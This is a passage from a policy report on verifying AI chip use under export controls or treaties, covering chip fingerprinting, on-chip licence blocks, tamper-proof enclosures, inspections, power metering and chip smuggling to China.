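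Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They treated eight of each ten runs as the factory record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run identified the chip 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, they identified the right chip every time, with a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of 98.5% to 100%.

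These results are impressive for software alone, but a large cluster would need better ones. If 1.2% of single checks failed among 100,000 chips, 1,200 genuine chips would be wrongly rejected in each round. Even the lower end of the interval for paired runs would allow 1,500 failures. Two chips are also more likely to look alike in a larger cluster, and Tee and Happel expect to need more measurements per chip.

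The length of the test is a more serious problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and an owner who found a way to run it faster could use the time saved to hide a move to a more distant location. Moving a chip from Singapore to Beijing could add as little as 45 ms to the reply, less than 1.6% of the running time. Tee and Happel acknowledge that overclocking, which means running a chip above its normal speed, could save that much time. To prevent this, the test would have to be much shorter or almost impossible to speed up.

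Recording the answers would also take time. A chip that had to answer one new seed a day for five years would need 1,825 seeds. Running each seed eight times, as in the experiment, would occupy the chip for nearly 12 hours before sale.

Other researchers have found similar differences in other chips. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) reports that a classifier could always distinguish two L40 chips by how long different parts of each took to reach its memory cache, although the average delay was almost identical. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) found that such patterns barely changed under heavy load. But its measurements came from a single run on each of two chips, and the chips were different models, which are easy to tell apart. The small rounding differences reported in *Timing and Memory Telemetry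 on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) are much less specific. They identify a chip's model but can't distinguish one H200 from another.

None of these studies included a test against a dishonest owner. Tee and Happel say their scheme is secure only if an attacker can't simulate a chip quickly and accurately enough to answer without it. They leave that question to future work, along with the effects of age, transport and temperature. A fingerprint also shows only which chip replied, so an owner who had altered the meter on a registered H200 might still pass.

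### Thousands of locks inside the chip

An enclosure concentrates its defences at the boundary, whereas *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading them through the chip in thousands of small security blocks.

When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and prevents the operation it controls from running. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authority that issues licences. The authority signs the number and returns it. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, and adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero the block prevents the operation again. Each licence is tied to a new random number, so the owner can't use it twice.

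The block that Petrie describes needs about 9,000 logic gates to check a signature, at roughly four transistors each. The random number generator can be tiny, at about 70 transistors in one published design. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors, which gives

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of an Nvidia H100

The percentage is a share of transistors, and it equals the share of the chip's area only if the blocks are as densely packed as the rest of the chip.

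Ansari doubts this budget because of experience with smartcards and payment terminals, where protection against leaks through power use or radio emissions takes up considerable space. Circuits that detect deliberate electrical disturbances also need space.

The first part of this objection has less force against Petrie's main design, which stores no secret on the chip, so leaks can't reveal a private key. The objection applies fully to the backup blocks Petrie also sketches, which do hold secrets and are meant for use if somebody breaks the main design's cryptography. Detectors for electrical disturbances would be useful in every block, and the chip has room for them. If protection made each block four times as large, 10,000 blocks would still take up only 2% of the transistors. Alternatively, 2,500 of the larger blocks would fit within the original 0.5%, though an attacker would have fewer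 to defeat.

Ansari compares security blocks with the flexHEG enclosure. The blocks have no single boundary to protect them, so each is physically exposed on the chip. The enclosure is easier to strengthen, but one breach could defeat it. To address the blocks' exposure, Petrie proposes putting the security transistors right next to the circuits they control, so that an attempt to edit one is likely to damage the other. This is plausible, but Petrie argues it from the design and reports no test on silicon.

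Security blocks can stop an unlicensed chip from working, but a block with no secret can't sign a report, so it can't show where a chip is or what it has done. A government that wanted both licensing and attestation might use security blocks for the licence and a modest enclosure to protect the device key. Petrie lists secure enclosures among the additional defences.

In such a system, a cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need a billion signed licences at every renewal, and another billion after a power cut, because the allowances return to zero. Mistakes would usually be reversible, though. A chip that stopped because its licences arrived late would start again when they came, whereas a chip with closed antifuses would be permanently unusable.

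### Heat and high-speed links

Petrie and Aarne give 1,200 watts as the heat from one Nvidia B200. The enclosure has to let this heat out while keeping tools from getting in. For a flat barrier between the chip and its cooler, the temperature difference is

Δ*T* = *PL*/(*kA*)

where *P* is the heat in watts, *L* the barrier's thickness, *k* its conductivity and *A* the area of the chip. Petrie and colleagues worked through the case of a chip that gives off 700 watts over 820 mm² behind 2 cm of solid copper. The chip would be about 42 °C hotter than the outside of the copper, or 62 °C if the outside stayed at 20 °C. At 1,200 watts over the same area, the difference would be 73 °C and the chip would reach 93 °C.

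The sensing meshes in Garb and colleagues' envelopes contain polyimide, a plastic that conducts heat less than a thousandth as well as copper. Even a tenth of a millimetre of it between the chip and its cooler would require a temperature difference of several hundred degrees to carry the chip's heat. An envelope like B-TREPID therefore has to enclose the cooler as well as the chip, and something has to carry the heat out through the envelope.

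For liquid cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the boundary, so that no pipe runs from outside to the chip. Air cooling needs openings, but a metal-coated foam could let air through without giving a tool a straight path, and a radio could check the foam's shape. Liquid cooling looks more practical, since racks such as Nvidia's 72-accelerator NVL72 already use it. Heat would affect the sensors, and the published temperature data for the COVER prototype stop at 60 °C.

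Cables also make AI chips hard to enclose. An HSM needs little more than a connection for requests and replies, while an AI chip exchanges huge amounts of data with neighbouring chips. Petrie and colleagues describe these connections between chips as potentially more extensive and delicate than an HSM's. If every chip has its own enclosure, all this data needs encryption when it leaves. Some network switches also combine data as it passes through, so they would have to decrypt it and would need protection themselves. An enclosure around a whole rack would keep most of the data inside, where it could stay unencrypted.

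### Repairs and false alarms

A rack-sized enclosure is easier to design and cool, but it is more likely to contain a broken part. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, where 466 interruptions occurred in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware, which is at most 363 interruptions (78% of 466), or about 0.15 per accelerator per year.

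Many of these would not have required anyone to open a machine. The table assumes that one in ten did and that failures were independent.

| Accelerators in one enclosure | Hardware interruptions a year, at most | Share of enclosures needing a repair within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| 4 (one NVL72 tray) | 0.6 | 6% |
| 72 (one NVL72 rack) | 11 | 67% |

The Llama 3 figures are from 2024, and newer chips may fail more or less often, but the pattern would be the same. For security, Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open an enclosure after sealing it. If each enclosure held one chip, this rule would waste 1.5% of the chips a year. If each held a rack of 72, most racks would develop a fault within a year that nobody could repair.

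Spare accelerators would help. Adding eight to a rack would require 11% more chips, and at these rates the spares would last about seven years on average. Petrie and Aarne think spares would work better in the NVL72, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's clusters, where each chip passes data to its neighbours and one failure complicates routing.

If technicians may open enclosures, somebody has to make sure that they don't tamper with the hardware and that each enclosure has a trustworthy seal afterwards. Across 100,000 accelerators, the same assumptions give about 1,500 repairs a year, or four a day, and a dishonest owner could hide tampering among them.

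False alarms would add to the losses. Petrie and Aarne want a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system at one point. But each extra sensor can also give false alarms. If a cluster had 100,000 enclosures with 20 sensors each, and each sensor gave a false alarm once in 10,000 years, the cluster would have 200 false alarms a year. Requiring two sensors to go off before the system responds would prevent nearly all false responses, but an attacker could then set off one sensor without consequences.

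The harm from a false alarm depends on how the enclosure responds. If it only erases a key, the manufacturer can inspect the chip and install a new key, but if it destroys the chip, the owner loses it. This is a strong reason to limit destruction to mechanisms that need it, such as licences under a treaty that a government might openly abandon. Erasing the key is enough for location checks.

Someone might also cause false alarms on purpose. Petrie and colleagues require that nobody be able to trigger the tamper response maliciously at scale. If an enclosure treated overheating as an attack, a saboteur or rival state could destroy a data centre's chips by shutting down its cooling.

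### Prototypes and timelines

Petrie and colleagues announced in 2024 that work had begun on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend the device to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype measured power use in fine detail. An owner can't easily falsify these measurements without altering the hardware. They provide useful information about a chip's work, but they don't show that an enclosure can keep an attacker out.

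Tamper evidence has the shortest timeline. Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centres with 2 to 10 person-years of work, and have a usable system within one to three years. They want outside experts to try to defeat the system before anyone relies on it. Designing an open guarantee processor would take another 10 to 40 person-years.

If the finished parts fitted easily into existing machines, deployment could follow within two to four years. Otherwise it would have to wait for accelerator designers to build the parts into new products. According to Ansari, CNAS estimates that it would take another four years after development before enough of the chips are in use.

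None of these estimates is for an enclosure that could stop a state acting openly. Petrie and Aarne treat building one as a possible separate project, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge whether it can succeed.

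## Inspections, seals and measurements made outside the chip

Even if a state could break into a chip's enclosure, doing so may leave detectable damage. A verifier who can visit the data centre and look for that damage relies less on the chip's own reports. Measuring the chip's electricity supply or repeating its calculations elsewhere reduces that reliance further. Each of these checks requires the verifier to trust another device or person, so it helps only if that device or person is easier to protect than the chip.

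### What nuclear inspectors rely on

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Plant operators report how much uranium or plutonium they hold, and inspectors visit to count the containers and measure a sample. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If the seal on a store is intact and the recording shows nobody going in, inspectors have less need to measure everything inside again. The agency also inspects buildings during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centres, where a hidden room could hold undeclared chips.

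A seal is useful only if somebody discovers in time that it has been broken. The IAEA's traditional detection deadlines depend on how quickly a state could turn the nuclear material into a weapon, and range from about a month for separated plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. For AI chips, the deadline would depend on the length of a training run. If a run takes three months, an annual visit could find the broken seal long after the developer has finished the model and copied it. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay on arms control and AI, that a verifier who learns of a violation this late has had no warning.

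Once tampering is discovered, somebody also has to act on it. In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The agency knew at once, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. For an AI agreement, Baker and colleagues list responses ranging from a request for clarification to military attack, with a temporary pause of the suspect cluster and sanctions in between. They also suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do.

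Ansari takes the IAEA as the model for AI governance. Shavit relied on inspections because most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. This is less reassuring than it was in 2023, because the forgery of AMD attestation reports described earlier required no physical access and so would leave no damage for an inspector to find. Inspections therefore have to be combined with some check on software.

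Chips also differ from plutonium in that they can be misused without changing the inventory. If a state diverts plutonium, less of it remains in the store, but a chip that has spent a month on forbidden training is still in its rack and looks the same as before. Counting chips can show that none has left. An inspector needs a record of their work or a measurement taken at the time to learn how they were used.

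### How reliable seals are

Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years testing commercial seals and found that most could be defeated quickly with simple tools. An intact seal is therefore weak evidence that an owner who has had months alone with the sealed hardware hasn't tampered with it, unless independent experts have tried hard to defeat that seal design and failed.

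The usual reply is that a seal is only one layer of protection. To tamper with a sealed chip unnoticed, an owner must also avoid the cameras and have the right chip in the right place when an inspector arrives. If an intrusion has a 50% chance of getting past the seal unnoticed and a 50% chance of getting past the cameras, and these chances are independent, it gets past both only 25% of the time. But they may not be independent in a building that the owner controls. The owner could stage a power failure that stops the cameras and provides an excuse for opening the rack.

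Baker and colleagues want tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site, like the IAEA's. Remote video is cheaper but easier to fake. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar compares site visits with video tours in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera, and warns that an owner could stage such a tour or generate the footage with AI. With either method, the verifier also has to trust the inspector, the maker of the seal, or the camera.

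### How many chips to examine

An inspector can examine a random sample, as a buyer can when looking for trojans, but may fail to recognise an altered chip. Let *f* be the share of chips that somebody has altered, *s* the chance that an examination recognises an altered chip, and *n* the number of chips examined. The chance of catching at least one is

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − *sf*)ⁿ

Suppose an owner has altered 1% of its chips and an inspector examines 300. If an examination always detects an altered chip (*s* = 1), the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. If an examination detects an altered chip only half the time (*s* = 0.5), the chance falls to 78%, and the inspector must examine about 600 chips to get back to 95%.

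| Share of chips altered | Chance that an examination recognises one | Detection with 300 examinations | Examinations needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 95% | 300 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 78% | 600 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 14% | 6,000 |

These figures hold only if the verifier has a complete list of the chips. If an owner keeps 10,000 unregistered chips in another building, no sample drawn from the register will include them. Baker and colleagues therefore want verifiers to track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international body with a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. Chips sold before such a registry existed would be harder to find.

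The sample must also be random, and the owner must not have time to swap a selected chip for a clean one. Avellar describes a plan in which a ping-based location check runs all the time and an anomaly triggers a video tour or a visit. This saves labour, but an owner who has copied a device key to a laptop in the right city produces no anomaly, so no inspector comes. Inspectors therefore also have to visit some chips that seem to be in order.

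The formula also assumes that each examination is an independent chance to spot tampering, which may be wrong. Suppose *s* is 0.5 because inspectors always recognise one method of tampering and never recognise another. An owner who knows this will use the second method. *s* will then be zero, and examining more chips will not help. The look-alike cells that defeat image-based examination are an example of such a method. Before deciding how many chips to sample, a verifier should have independent teams alter some chips to see which changes the inspectors miss.

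Sampling suits rules that an owner can break only by altering many chips. If ten altered devices among 100,000 are enough to join two clusters or falsify a count, *f* is 0.01%, and the formula gives about 30,000 examinations. Examining every device on the links between clusters would be better.

### Shavit's inspections

Shavit used similar arithmetic in 2023 to work out how many inspections a limit on training would need. The inspector confirms each selected chip's serial number, reads its log of weight snapshots and looks for signs of tampering. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in its data centre could remove any storage that holds secrets and send the chips to a neutral site.

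In Shavit's example, each chip saves a snapshot at random times, once every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips in a run save at least one within 30 days. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, spread over a year, needs about 4,000 H100s working at full speed. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, about 4% take part, and 60 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, uses about 1/400 as much computing, so catching it would take more than 24,000 inspections a year.

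Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit is not evidence of a violation. To catch every run above 10²⁶ operations, a verifier would have to set the formal limit at half that.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors worldwide enforcement would need. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, finding any run of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. The estimate assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip. If they missed half, enforcement would need about twice as many inspectors. The number of chips is also growing quickly. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023.

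### Recomputing declared work

An inspector who finds a snapshot still has to learn which training run produced it. In Shavit's scheme, the developer hands over a transcript of the run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Repeating the whole run would take too much compute, so the verifier picks random segments, reruns each one from the saved weights at its start, and checks whether the training leads to the saved weights at its end.

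The recomputation takes place on Shavit's neutral cluster, which both sides have to trust. Baker and colleagues describe how two states that distrust each other could share such a cluster. The verifier supplies and operates the machines, while the prover controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and searches people on their way out. A lot of secret data can go in, but only a small amount of information, such as "compliant" or "not compliant", comes out.

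The cluster may still need some of the prover's chips, because software written for one kind of chip often doesn't run on another. An American verifier might have to check Chinese work on Chinese chips, which could contain a trojan. An expert told Baker and colleagues that simulating an AI chip on other hardware costs about 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself, so simulation is practical only for tiny samples. The verifier could instead have the prover convert its code to run on trusted hardware, then check that the results roughly agree.

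A verifier who repeats an AI calculation may get a slightly different answer, because AI chips do many low-precision calculations in parallel and small differences in how they combine them change the last digits. If the verifier tolerates these differences, a dishonest prover could hide something in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes that the prover report enough extra information for a verifier to reproduce inference, the use of a trained model, exactly, so that the check becomes pass or fail. Training is harder to reproduce, although Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

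A prover might also invent a transcript that passes, for example by joining records of two different runs and presenting them as one. If the transcript has 10,000 segments and only the join is false, a verifier who recomputes 300 of them has a 3% chance of finding it. The verifier therefore needs tests that take little computation and cover every segment, such as a check for sudden jumps in the weights. Baker and colleagues also recommend that the starting weights and the order of the training data be verifiably random, which makes it much harder to arrange data to produce a chosen result. But nobody can shuffle the data in advance when the model generates it during training, as often happens in reinforcement learning. These defences have had only limited testing, and an unknown attack could still get past them.

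A cryptographic proof of inference would avoid the need for a trusted cluster, but full proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a method that needs less computation but gives statistical confidence instead of mathematical proof. The prover commits to a record of every step of the calculation, then reveals only a few randomly chosen entries.

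Like a signed log, a transcript covers only the work that the developer declares, so the verifier also has to monitor the machines.

### Recording network traffic

A network tap is a device on the cable between chips or servers that copies some of the data they exchange, so that a verifier can later compare it with the declared work. The verifier has to trust the tap instead of the chip. This is an improvement in some ways, because a tap can be simple, engineers can add it to machines already in use, and both sides can examine its design and take apart a random sample of taps.

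A tap would be most informative on the links between neighbouring chips or between a chip and its memory, but those are also the hardest places to put one. Baker and colleagues explain that the fast links between chips are proprietary, and that a chip's memory sits in the same package as the chip. Tapping either would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Links between servers are slower and have more open specifications, but a tap on them misses whatever happens inside each server. Even at about 100 gigabytes per second, a full recording would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the tap can record only a sample.

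Methods for analyzing the traffic are less developed than the tap that collects it. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of establishing, from a sample of traffic and a declaration, that the cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. Encryption makes this harder, because a tap reveals little about traffic that can't be decrypted. The operator would have to share the keys with chips that it supervises, or stop encrypting those links.

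*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes on a smaller task. Its tap covers every link between the data centre and the outside world. A developer could still train a forbidden model inside, but would have trouble getting it out over the network. Like seals, the tap depends on guards and inspectors, who must make sure that the building has no hidden transmitter and that nobody walks out with a hard drive.

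### Measuring power

Every calculation uses electricity, and a meter on the supply cable can measure how much without relying on the chip. The verifier has to trust the meter and keep it out of the operator's reach.

In April 2026, Ansari found no published study that measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) provided some figures that November. A probe recorded the current of one Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours while the chip trained a small model, ran inference or sat idle. Kimpson fitted a detector only to the permitted work, inference and idling, so that it would flag anything that looked different. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes in which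 training alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held, 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once. This approach is reasonable if the aim is to find large training runs, though nobody has shown how well it works.

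Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training. Kimpson reports that two such detectors reached 97% and 98% accuracy but caught as little as 43% of some disguised training they had not seen before. A detector fitted to permitted work avoids this weakness because it needs no examples of cheating, but it relies on a recording of permitted work made on the operator's own chips, which could be corrupted. In Kimpson's experiment, about 90 seconds of corrupted data in a recording of roughly half an hour reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The monitor raised no alarm on permitted work, and a test with ordinary training would not have exposed the fault. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording as carefully as it protects the probe. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector, and used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters,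 far smaller than a frontier model.

A single meter for a whole building would be easier to guard than 100,000 probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models such a meter and finds that training produces a regular pulse in the power supply, which inference does not. The result comes from modelled workloads, not from a real data centre whose operator was trying to hide the pulse.

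Measuring how much computation took place is harder than recognising its type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the relation

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀

where *P* is the power the meter reads, *F* the number of operations per second, *r* the energy per operation and *P*₀ everything else, such as cooling. The verifier knows only *P*. The operator can change *r* by choosing different number formats, data or voltages, so a small amount of expensive work can use the same power as a large amount of cheap work.

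Suppose the declared work takes up a share *h* of the machine's capacity, and each operation could plausibly cost between *r*low and *r*high. A dishonest operator does the declared work at the low cost and spends the energy saved on hidden work, which costs *r*hidden per operation. If the other power use is known exactly, the energy budget leaves room for hidden work of up to

*h* × (*r*high − *r*low) / *r*hidden

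as a share of capacity. If the declared work fills half the machine and costs between 1 and 1.4 units per operation, and hidden operations cost 0.8, the operator can hide work equal to 0.5 × 0.4/0.8, or 25% of capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the machine's free time.

On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that in the worst case the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. The 116% figure is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule designed to evade the meter did hide at least 41%. With every extra restriction they considered, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%.

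In a cluster of 100,000 chips, even 5.9% equals the full output of 5,900 chips. If the same share applied to H100s, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the hidden work could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 200 days. Power measurement can rule out a secret run that uses most of a cluster, but it can't enforce a fixed limit on training compute if the cluster is big enough.

### Asking the people who work there

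The developers of a large model can't easily keep their work secret from one another. OpenAI publicly credited 287 people for GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. Any of them might report a violation, or contradict a colleague in an interview. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers hold regular private meetings with staff, so that a meeting doesn't mark anyone as an informer. They also suggest rewarding reports that prove correct.

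GPT-4 had 85 core contributors. If each of 85 people has an independent 2% chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one does is 82%. With a group of ten, the chance falls to 18%, and a government would choose those ten for their loyalty and watch them closely. The number of people needed may also shrink as AI systems take over more of the work. Relying on whistleblowers also requires the verifier to trust a witness, who may be frightened, mistaken or under orders.

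Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the prover's cooperation. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Smaller countries would have to rely on the claims of larger ones, which may not reveal how they know.

Technicians who alter chips or falsify a power recording are also possible witnesses, which is a good reason to begin interviews and whistleblower programmes early, while engineers are still developing the taps and meters.

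### Checks that depend on one another

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers of verification: security features in the chip, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. A complete layer must establish that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known clusters did no undeclared work, and that no hidden clusters exist. A prover needs to defeat only the weakest of these four checks, so even good power meters are of little use if nobody looks for hidden clusters.

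Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent". If three fully independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 87.5% chance. But some of the technical checks depend on each other. The power meter can show that a cluster did no extra work only if recomputation has confirmed the declared work. Recomputation, in turn, is more convincing if the meter has shown that the prover had no spare computing power to fake a transcript. A verifier who counted them as two separate safeguards would be overconfident. An incomplete inventory is also a problem for all six layers, though intelligence agencies and whistleblowers can at least look beyond it.

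The new devices need protection too, and rival states may not trust the same manufacturer. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc build its own security processor to a common specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then use a secret backdoor in its own processor without being detected. The part that compares the outputs would need an enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Aarne and Petrie think that even if this raised the cost of security from 5% to 10% of a device's price, it would not rule out the idea.

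### Assurance against secrecy

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would help because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

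Daley expects the same problem with AI. To confirm that a training run stayed under a limit, a verifier may ask how many chips a laboratory has, how they are connected and when they are busy. The answers would also reveal how quickly the inspected state could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. If the state restricts access to protect these secrets, the verifier becomes less sure of compliance and asks for more access, which makes the state more worried about spying. Better analysis can worsen the dispute, because software that finds hidden training in records can also find other secrets in them. The state also has to consider what future software could extract from records that the verifier keeps.

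Power measurement can expose details of the model a chip is running. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's design from the magnetic field around a chip. The probe in Kimpson's experiment took about 200,000 readings a second, and a trace that detailed may well reveal more than whether the chip was training. A slower meter for the whole building would presumably reveal less, but the verifier would also learn less about each chip.

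Daley's main answer is "filterability", the requirement that a verification system separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. A trusted cluster that outputs only a verdict is one attempt at this. A power probe could similarly keep its readings on site and send only alarms, but both sides would then have to trust the processor that decides when to send one. Daley also wants researchers to test how much a system leaks when somebody queries it repeatedly or combines its answers with other information. Experiments have reduced leakage in six limited tasks, but Daley concedes that nobody has shown that filterability works for a whole system against a state.

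Testing cannot settle how much remaining doubt is acceptable. Opponents of the nuclear test ban could always point to a possible way of hiding an explosion, and opponents of an AI agreement will be able to do the same. Daley therefore proposes that governments, laboratories and chip makers test verification systems together before positions in treaty negotiations become fixed. They would agree on assumptions about the cheater and publish ranges of uncertainty. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and many of its ideas became part of the verification system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. That work took two decades, and Daley wants much shorter cycles for AI. These could begin with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

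## What smuggling and the first deployed systems show

Nobody has yet run the trials Daley wants, but smugglers have been testing American export controls since October 2022. They have taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, apparently without needing to alter them. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use software that reports where their chips are, so smugglers may face a new obstacle.

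### How many chips reach China

An exported chip is diverted when it is moved to a place or user that its export licence does not allow. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The remaining dispute is about how many chips are being diverted.

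CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips provide around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. This share is harder to estimate than the number of smuggled chips because it also depends on how many chips China has made itself or bought legally.

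Sales records give a rough check on these numbers. C4ADS, an American non-profit funded mostly by the US government, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, or roughly 130,000 a year, which is close to CNAS's median. The match could be partly luck, since black-market prices vary and some of the money may have paid for whole servers.

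Culper Research alleges that China accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, through illegal diversion and Southeast Asian intermediaries. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the allegation in a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. Culper is a short seller, which profits when a company's share price falls, and its figure doesn't separate smuggled chips from sales to intermediaries that may have been legal.

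### Shell companies, false papers and dummy servers

C4ADS describes three smuggling routes. In one, a Chinese university or research institute includes Nvidia chips in a large contract with many suppliers, and a small regional firm delivers them. In another, a shipment passes through Vietnam, India or Malaysia. C4ADS found $13.4 million of restricted chips that took this route between 2022 and 2025. Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, which make a stop there plausible, and some of the chips went on to Hong Kong. Customs records for several valuable shipments listed no weight or freight cost and gave suspiciously round values.

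The third route uses companies whose real owners are hard to identify. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS attributes $4.6 billion of hardware to this route, all of it through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware from 2023 to 2025. That is more than 99% of the money C4ADS traced, so the total depends almost entirely on what happened to one company's purchases. Megaspeed's ownership is "unresolved", and the US government is investigating whether it smuggled chips to China. Huang (2026) told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still looking into it. If most of the hardware is still in Southeast Asia, C4ADS has documented a large opportunity for smuggling but only a modest amount of actual smuggling.

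Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that in a typical scheme, a shell company or distributor legally imports chips into a third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment might contain a handful of chips or 10,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026 prosecutors accused three men of diverting servers to China and putting dummy servers in their place for inspectors to find. Singapore has charged three other men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek.

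### Why nobody had to open a chip

No one is reported to have extracted a device key, altered firmware or broken into a chip's package in any of these cases. The smugglers deceived people with false labels, papers and companies. This is weak evidence about how hard it would be to tamper with a governed chip, because the chips in these cases didn't check anything. An H100 works as well in Shenzhen as in Singapore, and nobody required proof of its location, so a smuggler would have gained nothing by spending money on a laboratory to tamper with it.

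The publicly known cases are also a biased sample. Investigators found these schemes through customs records, company registers and informants, which are good at exposing suspicious trade but would be much less likely to reveal that somebody had secretly copied a key.

Even an unhardened check would have stopped some of these tricks. A dummy server has no device key, so an inspector who had each machine sign a fresh challenge would have found the dummies at once. Relabeling a box doesn't change the key inside the chip. Simple attestation would therefore force smugglers to try something harder than they have needed to so far. But nobody can tell from past cases how many would give up and how many would tamper with chips.

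### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can also use restricted chips without moving them, by renting time on a data centre in another country and sending its work there over the internet. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

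Location verification can't detect rental, however well the manufacturer protects the chip. A rented chip in Malaysia correctly reports that it is in Malaysia, whoever is using it. To identify the user, the authority needs the data centre's customer records. It may also need to know who owns the companies named in them, because shell companies can hide a tenant as easily as a buyer.

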